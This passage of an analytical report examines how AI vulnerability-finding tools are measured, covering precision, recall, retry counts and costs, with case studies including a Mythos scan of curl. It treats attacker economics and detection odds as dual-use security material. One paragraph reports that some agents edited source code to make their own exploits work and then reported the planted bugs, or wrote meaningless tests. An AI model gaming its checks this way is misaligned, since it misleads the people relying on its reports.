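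Some benchmarks contain no sound cases. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether cheaper models can rediscover vulnerabilities that AI has already found, and every task contains a real flaw. It therefore can't provide a false positive rate, and it calls unmatched findings "unverified" instead of false. It also reports that the systems produced three or four distinct findings for each known vulnerability they discovered. This ratio is a useful measure of how much reviewing the findings require, and it can be calculated without deciding what counts as a sound case.

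### Tests with patched code and negative controls

To test a model on sound code as well as flawed code, researchers can pair a function that has a known vulnerability with the version in which the maintainers fixed it. A model that understands the flaw should flag the first and clear the second. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used 187 such pairs from 60 projects. Without reasoning, a DeepSeek model detected 45% of the vulnerable functions and cleared roughly 73% of the patched ones. With reasoning, it detected 78% but cleared only 36%. It flagged more functions of both kinds without getting much better at telling them apart. A report that gave only the detection rates would make this look like a large improvement.

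If 1% of functions were flawed, a model that detected 78% of them and cleared 36% of the sound ones would have a precision of about 1%. The model would do better on ordinary code, because patched functions are almost identical to flawed ones and so are among the hardest sound functions to recognise. This is spectrum bias, though in medicine it usually runs in the opposite direction.

A correct verdict may also rest on a wrong explanation. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, the newest from 2025, on 114 vulnerabilities and their patched versions. In 30.3% of the correct verdicts, the model had not identified the true cause. In one example, a Claude model correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to the wrong line and described the faulty line as good practice. Even strong models such as Grok-4 reasoned correctly about both versions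 in fewer than 30% of the pairs. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged the explanations, but it agreed with human experts about 95% of the time on a sample of 400. If a finding counts as correct merely because it flags the right function, the tool's precision will look higher than it would to a maintainer who has to fix the flaw from the report.

Other tests use benign functions that are not necessarily patched versions of the flawed ones. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on 78 vulnerable and 72 benign functions in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026). They also tested a specialised model from their own company, SuperIntel, and argue that security work needs specialised models.

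A third method is the negative control, a case in which there is nothing to find. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 the old and new versions of 25 software packages and asked it to identify the security problem, if any, that each update fixed. Five of the updates were controls. Two left the program unchanged, and three contained only maintenance changes or rebuilt software. The table compares these tests with that of Liu and Gao.

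| Test | Model | Flawed cases detected | Sound cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gao, patched functions | DeepSeek, without reasoning | 45% | about 73% |
| Liu and Gao, patched functions | DeepSeek, with reasoning | 78% | 36% |
| Dahiya and colleagues, benign functions | Codex 5.3 | 82% | 85% |
| Dahiya and colleagues, benign functions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 64% |
| Dahiya and colleagues, benign functions | Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 54% |
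| Dahiya and colleagues, benign functions | SuperIntel's own model | 85% | 90% |
| David and Gervais, control updates | GPT-5.5 | 50% | 100% |

SuperIntel's model had the best specificity in the test by Dahiya and colleagues, but its lead was small. It wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 benign functions, while Codex 5.3, the best of the general-purpose models, flagged 11. A difference of four functions could easily be due to chance, and SuperIntel had an interest in the outcome. The large differences among the general-purpose models are more convincing. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 33 benign functions, three times as many as Codex.

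None of these results contradicts the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Liu and Gao, and Dahiya and colleagues, asked models to judge single functions, whereas Anthropic's models could run the program to test a suspected flaw, and many weakly supported ones never became candidates. The tests do show that a model's initial judgment of code can be unreliable, which is a good reason to report how many suspected flaws a system discarded.

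David and Gervais's perfect score on the five controls does not establish a low false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flagged 45% of such updates would still have a 5% chance of passing all five. If we leave out the two in which nothing had changed, a tool that flagged 63% would have the same chance of passing the other three. To show with 95% confidence that a tool flags fewer than 1% of sound cases, a tester would need about 300 controls with no false alarms. Patched code could supply that many, since each time maintainers fix a vulnerability, a developer can rerun the same search on the corrected code.

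## Recall and the flaws nobody counted

Recall is the share of real flaws that a search finds. To calculate it, a developer has to know how many flaws the software contains, and nobody knows that for any large program. Even if reviewers checked all 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard, they would learn nothing about the flaws the search missed. Announcements of newly found vulnerabilities therefore almost never include a recall figure. Semgrep could give one for Mythos only because its test set held a known number of flaws.

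Researchers can still estimate recall by testing a model on known flaws, planting flaws of their own, comparing two independent searches of the same code, or waiting to see what other people find. All four methods tend to overestimate recall.

### Flaws that someone has already found

The largest recent test of this kind is in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs and had each tool search the whole project, not just the flawed function. A tool scored a hit if it reported the right place in the code. The table covers the 110 flaws in C and C++ projects, which were memory leaks, uses of memory after the program had released it, and uses of empty pointers.

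| Tool | Type | Reports | Known flaws found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | General AI agent | 163 | 66 | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | General AI agent | 244 | 65 | 59% | 27% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | Specialised AI tool | 78 | 2 | 2% | 3% |
| KNighter with GPT-5.4 | Specialised AI tool | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| CodeQL | Conventional scanner | 1,131 | 15 | 14% | 1% |
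| Clang Static Analyzer | Conventional scanner | 23 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | Conventional scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The precision figures are probably a little low because the researchers, like Tal and colleagues, counted a report as false if it didn't match a known flaw. The recall figures average very different kinds of flaw. Claude Code found 80% of the memory leaks but only 36% of the uses of released memory.

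RepoAudit's result shows that a good score on a few examples may not hold on a larger set. Its developers had tested it on only four known flaws in the Linux kernel, each contained in a single function. On the larger set, it missed 108 of 110 flaws.

The agents' recall also depended heavily on the information they had about each project. Most misses occurred because the agents didn't identify which of a project's own functions reserve or release memory, or didn't check every place that uses those functions. When the researchers supplied a correct list of the functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. A developer could truthfully publish either figure for the same model, so a recall figure needs a description of the information the model was given.

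Memorisation is the main weakness of tests on known flaws. Li and colleagues took their cases from published collections, and the models may have been trained on the flaws, the fixes or the advisories. The researchers switched off internet search, which stops an agent from looking up an answer but not from remembering it. They also ran the tools on 24 current projects, and for 21 of these they used code newer than the agents' training data. But nobody knows how many flaws those versions contain, so in this half of the study the researchers could measure false alarms but not recall. Of 6,442 sampled warnings from all the tools, 5,896 (92%) were labelled false. Most of the labels came from Codex, one of the tools under test, and people checked a sample.

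The agents could have found some of the flaws from memory, though they clearly did not remember them all, since they missed two-fifths and did worse on those in large files. A tester can check for memorisation by comparing recall, the share of flaws found, on flaws published before and after the model's training data ends. A sharp drop on the newer flaws would suggest memorisation, but those flaws may also be harder to find because earlier tools have already caught the easy ones.

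### One flaw and a hundred runs

A researcher can avoid memorisation by testing a model on a flaw he found himself that is too recent to be in the model's training data. The security researcher Sean Heelan described such a test in a May 2025 blog post, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. While auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, he had found that the login code could use memory after it had been released. He gave o3, OpenAI's then-new model, about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, asked it to look for errors of that type, and repeated the test 100 times.

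OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that there was no bug, and it produced 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code instead, it found the flaw in only one of 100 runs, but in another run it found a similar flaw that he had not known about.

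If Heelan had written only that o3 could find a real flaw in the Linux kernel, he would have been right, but readers could not have told whether it succeeded 8% of the time or 80%. With the full counts, they can work out what a longer search would achieve. If each run has a chance *p* of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 8%, ten runs would find the flaw 57% of the time and thirty runs 92% of the time, so recall depends on the length of the search and is not a fixed property of the model. Thirty runs would also produce about eight false reports.

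Heelan's test is a limited measure of recall. It covers a single flaw, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8% result runs from about 4% to 15%. He also chose the code and the type of error to look for, which a model searching an unfamiliar project would have to do for itself. But he published the misses and false reports along with the hits, which makes his post a better example of disclosure than many announcements with far larger numbers.

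### Planted flaws

A tester who inserts flaws into sound code knows how many there are, and the model cannot have seen them before. The tester can also vary their difficulty and plant enough of them to estimate recall precisely.

Planted flaws are hard to make realistic. The easiest to plant are local ones, such as a deleted check on the length of an input, but these are a minority in curl. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by late November, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Many of the others are logic errors. For example, curl may reuse an existing connection after the user has changed the security settings, a flaw that a model can detect only by working out how several parts of the program interact. A model that found 90% of deleted length checks might find very few logic errors like this.

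Planted code may also look out of place. If a model has learned to detect odd lines in otherwise careful code, it will find planted flaws more easily than mistakes that experienced programmers made and reviewers accepted. Planted flaws are therefore more useful for comparing two models, or for checking that a search works at all, than for estimating how many real flaws the search would miss.

### The overlap between two searches

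Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for software flaws. If one search finds *n*₁ flaws, an independent search finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

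*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 12 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, so the first team's estimated recall is 40%. Together the teams found 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 that neither found.

The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one the first team missed. That fails if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

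| | Flaws present | Found by team A | Found by team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 250 | 60 | 60 | 34 |

The formula gives 60 × 60 / 34, or about 106 flaws, when there are 250. Each team would appear to have a recall of 57%, but the true figure is 24%. The teams' findings overlap so much because both teams find the easy flaws, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws remain.

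This problem is probably serious for AI searches. Codex and Claude Code come from different companies, but in the study by Li and colleagues, both did worst on uses of released memory, and about nine-tenths of each agent's misses had the same two causes. Two teams that used these agents would therefore tend to miss the same flaws. Comparing an AI search with a different method, such as an audit by people, would give a more believable estimate. If the teams divide the code between them, they will have few findings in common, and the formula will instead overestimate the total.

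Both teams must also search the same version of the software without seeing each other's results. Maintainers usually fix a flaw soon after someone reports it, so the next search can't find it. Duplicate reports, which arrive before a fix is public, can partly substitute for two searches of the same version. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, expected an unusual number of duplicates once they reopened. If a project published its duplicate counts, outsiders would have some idea of how much different searches overlap.

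The formula is useless when the counts are small. A month after the Mythos scan, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. By 12 June, curl's maintainers were treating one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The Mythos scan also had one confirmed vulnerability. The formula would put the total at one if the two were the same vulnerability, and would require dividing by zero if they were different. On 12 June, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

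### What one scan of curl missed

The remaining method is to wait for other people to find flaws that were already in the code when a model searched it, which would show that the model missed them. Curl is unusually well suited to this because its maintainers publish which releases each vulnerability affects, and Stenberg has published the full log of the Mythos scan under his username, bagder. The log, *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026), identifies the exact version of the code that Mythos searched on 6 May 2026.

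The one vulnerability from the scan can't be fairly compared with the 81 that curl confirmed in 2026, because some of those had been fixed before May, some entered the code afterwards, and some were not yet public in November. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in total by the time of the scan and 239 by mid-November, an increase of 51. Curl 8.20.0 was released a week before the scan, so it is a good stand-in for the code Mythos searched. Curl's version table shows how many of the 51 affect that release.

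| When curl published them | New vulnerabilities | Already present in 8.20.0 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 18 | 18 |
| September to mid-November 2026 | 33 | 28 |
| Total | 51 | 46 |

The 46 include the flaw that Mythos found, so the scan's recall was at most 1 in 46, or about 2%. If the other five entered the code in the week between the release and the scan, recall was 1 in 51, also about 2%.

The dates support counting these flaws as misses. CERT-Renater, the French research network's security team, reproduced twelve of the June advisories in its *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026). Curl received the report of the Mythos finding on 6 May and reports of the other eleven flaws between 8 May and 10 June. The remaining six June flaws have higher CVE numbers than the Mythos finding, and the rest of the flaws became public only in September or later, so curl almost certainly received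 nearly all of those reports after the scan too.

The log also shows which parts of curl Mythos had examined and considered clean. Curl later confirmed flaws in several of them.

| Area that Mythos considered clean | Flaw confirmed later | Severity | In curl since version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 | Use of released memory during uploads | High | 8.12.0 |
| SASL, a login method | Memory released twice | Medium | 8.15.0 |
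| TFTP, an old file-transfer protocol | Confusion between sending and receiving | Low | 7.15.0 |
| WebSocket, for two-way connections | Exhaustion of memory | Low | 8.16.0 |
| Domain names in cookies | Cookies sent to unrelated sites | Low | 7.46.0 |

The cookie flaw involves a dot at the end of a domain name, and trailing dots were on the scan's list of things to look for. Mythos also searched specifically for errors in how curl reuses connections, and found its one vulnerability there. Within a week, other people had reported two more errors of that kind, one of which had been in curl since March 2001 (Arghire, 2026, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*).

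According to the log's summary, Mythos found no memory-safety vulnerabilities because of curl's careful defences. Mythos did find none, but the code contained several. The high-severity one, in the HTTP/2 code, could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine under unusual conditions. The curl project had not published a vulnerability that serious since 2023.

Still, the 2% comes from one scan with one setup and shouldn't be treated as Mythos's recall in general. Because the scan had only one hit, a true recall of up to about 11% is plausible given chance alone. The setup also favoured precision over recall. Before Mythos could list a vulnerability, it had to trace the dangerous data back to an outside source, rule out every earlier safeguard and state the exact consequence. It also assumed at the start that the most heavily used parts of curl were unlikely to contain vulnerabilities.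 A repeat of the same scan might have found different flaws, as Heelan's runs did.

This also compares Mythos with everyone else who searched curl over the following months. Several engineers at the security company Aisle worked on curl with its AI tools for about a year, and they account for 35 published vulnerabilities. Aisle and other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes before May, so Mythos could find only the flaws that remained. Its recall would probably be higher on a project that nobody had scanned. Anthropic's scanning service later found the HTTP/2 flaw, which suggests that a different setup or a newer model could do better on the same code.

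The estimate may be too low, because some of the 46 may match lesser bugs or doubtful items in the log, which would mean that Mythos detected those problems but misclassified them. But curl surely contains flaws that nobody has found yet, and each one would lower the recall, so the estimate will probably fall as people keep searching.

### When a claim needs a recall figure

People who defend software need to know a search's recall if they plan to treat a small number of findings as evidence that few flaws remain. A search with recall *r* that finds *k* flaws has missed about *k*(1 − *r*)/*r* others. A company whose scan finds five flaws can expect about one more if recall is 80%, but about 45 more if recall is 10%. The company might reasonably release its product after fixing the five if recall is 80%, but at 10% it should keep looking, and would be wrong to cancel its other security tests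 because an AI scan found few flaws.

A defender who runs a model once, with an 8% chance of finding a particular flaw, is poorly protected against an attacker who runs the same model a hundred times. The most useful figure is then the share of flaws discoverable by the attacker that the defender would find first. This share depends on how long each of them searches.

Confirmed examples are enough to prove that a model can find serious vulnerabilities, so that claim does not need a recall figure. A model with low recall can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one flaw, and a search that finds 2% of the flaws in a program with 50 will find one. Critics cited the single curl finding as evidence that Mythos was mostly marketing. They had a fair point about how it compared with other tools, but one poor result on a heavily searched project is weak evidence of what the model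 can do elsewhere.

A minimum disclosure standard should require a recall figure only when a developer claims that a search was thorough, that software is now secure, or that a model lacks an ability. The developer should then state which flaws it used for the test, whether they could have been in the model's training data, and how many runs it made. Requiring a recall figure with every announcement would probably do harm, because the easiest way to produce one is to test a model on famous old flaws that it may have memorized.

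For all other claims, the developer can state that it did not measure recall and record what others would need to estimate it later: the exact version of the code, the date of the search, the parts the model examined and the parts where it found nothing. The curl log contains all of this, and a developer can save the same information with almost no extra work while a search is running. Publication may have to wait until the maintainers have fixed the reported flaws, but the delay does little harm because it takes months anyway for others to find the flaws that the search missed.

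## What the search and the checking cost

Before announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers ran it about a thousand times to search the OpenBSD operating system for flaws, for under $20,000 in total. The search produced several dozen findings, according to Carlini and colleagues. The most serious was the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50.

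The $50 covers only the run that found the flaw, and nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the number "only makes sense with full hindsight". Finding a similar flaw in another system would also mean paying for the runs that fail. The average run cost about $20. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a flaw, finding one would cost $20,000 on average, and a search of a thousand runs would still have a 37% chance of finding none. This calculation is simplified, since each copy of the model concentrated on a different file and much depended on whether the search reached the right one.

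The $20,000 overstates the cost of an ordinary finding. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, took "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 each. But that is the cost before anyone outside Anthropic has checked the finding. Carlini and colleagues did not state how many of the OpenBSD findings proved real or how long the checking took.

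### One success and many attempts

Success per attempt is the share of attempts that reach the goal. Success within *k* attempts is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. A company that announces that its model built a working exploit is reporting a success within *k* attempts, often without giving *k*.

Heelan's 2025 test, in which models looked for a known flaw in the Linux kernel, shows how much this can hide. The first column gives his measurements over 100 runs, and the others are calculated from these, assuming the runs are independent.

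| Model and amount of code | Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8% | 57% | over 99% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3% | 26% | 95% | 33 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100 |

With 100 attempts, o3 and Sonnet 3.7 both look almost certain to find the flaw in the shorter code, though Sonnet needs nearly three times as many attempts as o3. More attempts also bring more false reports. In the test with 12,000 lines of code, Heelan put the ratio of real to false reports at about 1 to 50.

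An average success rate can also mislead readers about how many flaws a model can exploit. Suppose a model attacks ten flaws and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. If it has a 10% chance on every flaw, it will probably exploit all ten given 50 attempts at each. If it always succeeds on one flaw and never on the other nine, it will exploit only that one. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the developer reports the number of attempts and successes for each flaw.

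In Anthropic's Firefox benchmark, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits, but Carlini and colleagues did not report the exact number of attempts. They wrote that the earlier model, Opus 4.6, made "several hundred" and that they re-ran the same experiment for Mythos. Mythos's success rate would be 60% with 300 attempts and 20% with 900. They also did not state how many different flaws the 181 exploits used. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, so the advance is very large either way, but an attacker's budget would depend on the missing numbers.

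Another test in the same account is easier to interpret because each model had only one try at each entry point, so nobody can have picked the best of many. Entry points are the places where outside data enters a program, and the researchers tested roughly 7,000 of them in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos took full control of ten programs, about one success per 700 attempts, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 took control of none. The researchers gave no cost for this test.

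Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* gives the cost of both the winning run and the wider search for a later experiment, in which AI agents wrote exploits for a new flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. On the hardest task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded after about three hours, at a cost of about $50. Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he put the true cost closer to $150. That is about three times the cost of the winning run, compared with up to 400 times for OpenBSD.

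### Cost per confirmed finding

A search costs money in two ways, because someone has to run the model and someone has to check what it reports. Both belong in the price of a result:

cost per confirmed finding = (runs × cost per run + candidates × checking time × wage) / confirmed findings

Suppose a team spends $20,000 on computing for runs that produce 40 candidates. Checking each candidate takes four hours at $100 an hour, so checking all 40 costs $16,000. If 20 turn out to be real, the total of $36,000 works out to $1,800 per confirmed finding. If the team instead announced the computing cost divided by the number of candidates, the figure would be $500. The table changes one assumption at a time.

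| Assumption | Cost of runs | Cost of checking | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20,000 | $16,000 | 20 | $1,800 |
| Computing costs a tenth as much | $2,000 | $16,000 | 20 | $900 |
| Checking takes one hour | $20,000 | $4,000 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Only 5 candidates are real | $20,000 | $16,000 | 5 | $7,200 |
| 400 candidates, of which 20 are real | $20,000 | $160,000 | 20 | $9,000 |

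Cheaper computing only halves the total cost here, because checking costs the same. The checking cost per confirmed finding is the cost of checking one candidate divided by the precision, which is the share of candidates that are real. At $400 a candidate, that is about $425 at 94% precision and about $3,600 at 11%.

Pesoli and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate what it cost to check the 112 bug reports that Opus 4.6 produced on Firefox. They assume that an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, which puts the total between $5,600 and $56,000. That is $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 reports they count as accepted vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts all 112 as true positives, which lowers the figure to $50 to $500 each. Pesoli and colleagues note that this is a sensitivity check, not a measurement, because nobody has published the actual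 hours. Still, the estimate shows that checking can cost as much as the search.

The price also depends on which attempts a developer counts. Carlini and colleagues describe two exploits that Mythos wrote for known flaws in the Linux kernel, one for under $1,000 and the other for under $2,000. The model had picked 40 flaws from a list of 100 and exploited more than half of them, and the researchers chose the two exploits they thought best showed its ability. They did not give the cost of the failures. They also spent "several days" verifying the two exploits by hand and writing them up. If that meant one person working three eight-hour days at Pesoli and colleagues' wages, the labor cost $2,400 to $6,000, compared with under $3,000 for the computing.

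If a search confirms nothing, the formula divides by zero and gives no cost per finding. In *BountyBench* (2025), which compares what AI agents spend with the rewards companies had offered for the same flaws, an agent using o3 spent $367.71 looking for vulnerabilities and earned nothing. A developer should therefore publish total spending as well as the cost per finding. It should also report the number of runs and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), because prices differ between models and change over time.

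### The hours people spend

By May 2026, Anthropic was finding flaws in open-source software faster than people could triage, report and patch them, according to its update on Project Glasswing. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

A patch took two weeks to arrive, but the work on it could have taken one hour or eighty. Anthropic publishes counts of candidates, reviews and patches, but not the hours worked by its own staff, the six security firms it pays or the maintainers.

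Cloudflare searched its own software with Mythos and found that tentative reports from AI models vastly outnumber solid ones. Cloudflare considers this acceptable while exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue, where someone has to spend time dismissing every speculative report. Mythos made fewer such reports than earlier models and often supplied a working demonstration, which cut the time needed to decide on a report.

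The company then built a system in which other AI agents check the candidates before people see them. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives these counts:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the main search | 20,799 |
| Survived the first check by AI agents | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from other searches | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
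| Set aside as low-risk or assigned to the wrong project | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

This is unusually full disclosure for a company describing its own systems. Readers can see how much the AI checks removed, but not how many of the 7,245 the engineers agreed with. Cloudflare says that the first search for flaws uses nearly all the computing and that each later pass costs about half as much, but it gives no dollar amounts. Its section on engineering hours saved gives machine time instead, such as about 14 hours to search a typical project and propose fixes. A person must still review every fix. If each review took an hour, 7,245 fixes would take one engineer more than three years.

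The best public estimate of human effort comes from curl, whose maintainers have no AI product to sell. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each vulnerability report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. This rough range comes from his experience, not from timesheets. Some of the volunteers had only about three hours a week for curl.

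At that rate, the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in November 2026 would have taken 68 to 540 hours to check. Curl's maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, which would make 14 to 108 hours per vulnerability. Counting every real defect, the checking would have taken about 2 to 13 hours each. The true figures could be outside these ranges, because reports in 2025 were often nonsense, while those in 2026 are longer and usually describe something real. Stenberg says only that the maintainers "worked fiercely" for days. When he wrote, they still had eleven of the bugs to deal with, and he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

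Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' work. In mid-2025, curl received about two reports a week, and about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, of much higher quality. If each report took as much effort as estimated in 2025, the weekly workload would have risen from between 3 and 24 hours to between 11 and 84. A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false report. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says that for each one he verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory and discusses it all with the reporter and the security team. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, and this work was taking up almost all of his days.

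The formula includes checking time but not the work that follows, so it understates how much work a confirmed finding creates for a maintainer. It also leaves out the work that maintainers put off. According to Stenberg, vulnerability reports had crowded out other work at curl. When the project stopped accepting them in July 2026, its maintainers went back to reviewing new features and improving neglected parts of the code.

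Some organisations have responded by asking the people who submit reports to do more of the checking. GitHub now asks for a working demonstration with each report about its own products, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*. Other companies have closed their reward programmes. A demonstration saves the recipient time, but it no longer shows that a person has put in much effort, since a model can write one after a prompt or two.

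Few organisations that publish counts of AI-found flaws also publish the cost of both the computing and the checking.

| Source | Attempts and computing | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, OpenBSD | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | not stated |
| Carlini and colleagues, two Linux exploits | under $1,000 and under $2,000, without failed attempts | "several days", including the write-up |
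| Anthropic, May 2026 | not stated | numbers of reviews, no hours |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | machine hours, no dollars | not stated |
| Heelan, QuickJS | ten runs per agent, about $30 each with Opus 4.5 | not stated |
| Stenberg, curl, 2025 | not applicable | 3–4 people per report, 0.5–3 hours each |

### Why false alarms may cost an attacker little

Critics of AI security claims often point to low precision, and for a maintainer with three hours a week they are right to. But it doesn't follow that a model with low precision is harmless. The argument against that conclusion has three premises:

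1. An attacker can test automatically whether a candidate works.
2. A failed test costs the attacker only computing time.
3. The attacker needs only a few flaws that work and can ignore the rest.

If all three are true, an attacker can have a model produce thousands of mostly bad candidates, test them all and keep the few that succeed.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes an essay that describes exploit outcomes as "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". Heelan's experiment worked this way. His system ran each exploit and checked whether it made the program do something it normally can't, so no person had to judge the result. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios.

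In an invented example, a search costs $20,000 and produces 4,000 candidates, of which 20 are real, a precision of 0.5%. Under the cost formula, a maintainer who spends $400 checking each candidate pays $81,000 per real flaw, including the search. An attacker whose automatic test costs $1 per candidate pays $1,200. A model can therefore be too expensive to be useful to the maintainer even when it is a bargain for the attacker.

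Defenders can run the same automatic tests. Cloudflare treats any finding without a working demonstration as fake. This reduces the work of triage, but it may also discard real flaws that the model failed to demonstrate. Discarding a real flaw is worse for a defender than for an attacker, who loses only an opportunity, because someone else may later exploit the flaw.

### Where testing and retrying fail

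A crash check can't confirm a logic error, where the program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules. This is probably a smaller problem for attackers than for maintainers, who have to decide whether the behaviour breaks a rule. An attacker who wants to read someone else's messages only needs to check whether they appeared.

Models can also pass a test by cheating. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their own exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that proved nothing. Cloudflare now runs each demonstration on an untouched copy of the code. An attacker could do the same, so cheating adds to the cost of testing but doesn't prevent it.

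Building a copy that behaves like the real target is harder. Carlini and colleagues warn that just compiling the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break their exploits. The Firefox benchmark left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over part of the program. Several hundred attempts in the Opus 4.6 experiment cost about $4,000, or $2,000 for each of its two exploits, but Pesoli and colleagues rightly object to treating that as the price of an attack on a real browser. If the target is an online service whose software is not public, the attacker may have no copy to test on.

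The second premise fails when an attacker has to experiment on a live system. Heelan distinguishes writing an exploit, which an agent can do on its own machine, from moving through a victim's network, keeping access to it and stealing data. In those later steps, one wrong action can alert the defenders, who may remove the intruder and learn enough to stop the whole operation.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is

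*p* / (*p* + *d*)

| Success per attempt | Chance of getting caught per attempt | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 100% |
| 8% | 2% | 80% |
| 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 1% | 8% | 11% |

A model with a 1% success rate will eventually succeed against a private copy if its owner can pay for enough attempts. If each attempt on a live network carries a 2% risk of detection, the same model will usually get caught before it succeeds, however much its owner can spend. Success per attempt therefore matters far more in a live attack. False alarms also harm the attacker there, since acting on a wrong belief is one way to get caught.

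In January 2026, Heelan thought his experiments provided little evidence about this part of an attack. He knew of no company that had fully automated the similar work of running production servers, and took this as a hint that AI could not yet automate these steps either. But he thought it would be surprising if models could learn that work but not these steps. By May, according to Anthropic's update, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. The update leaves out how many attempts this took and whether a mistake could have ended the exercise, so readers can't tell which row of the table is closest to the model's performance.

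The third premise is mostly sound, but an exploitable flaw is valuable to an attacker only if it is better than the alternatives. Pesoli and colleagues cite a Verizon study in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and by abusing passwords or other credentials in 22%. An attacker who can buy a stolen password cheaply has little use for a new flaw that costs $1,200. By contrast, a broker offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for an unknown, working method of breaking into iPhones. A model that could reliably produce one for $20,000 would transform that market. A flaw that only crashes OpenBSD is a different kind of product, even if the search cost the same.

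Cheap searches may matter most for software that attackers have so far ignored. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) defines an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. If each victim is worth $1, attacking a program with 10,000 users loses money at $20,000 per exploit but makes money at $1,800, while popular software is worth attacking at either price.

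Economists' models of attack point to the same quantity, the success an attacker gets for each dollar spent. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the key for attackers is how much each extra dollar raises their chance of success. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that an attacker gives up when defenders act fast enough to exceed a threshold of *vr*/*c*, where *v* is the value of a successful attack, *r* is how productive the attacker's search is and *c* is the cost of a unit of searching. Doubling the search's productivity raises the threshold as much as halving its cost. Neither paper measures these quantities for a particular AI model, but together they explain why the danger remains unclear unless a developer reports both successes and spending.

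### Which costs to report
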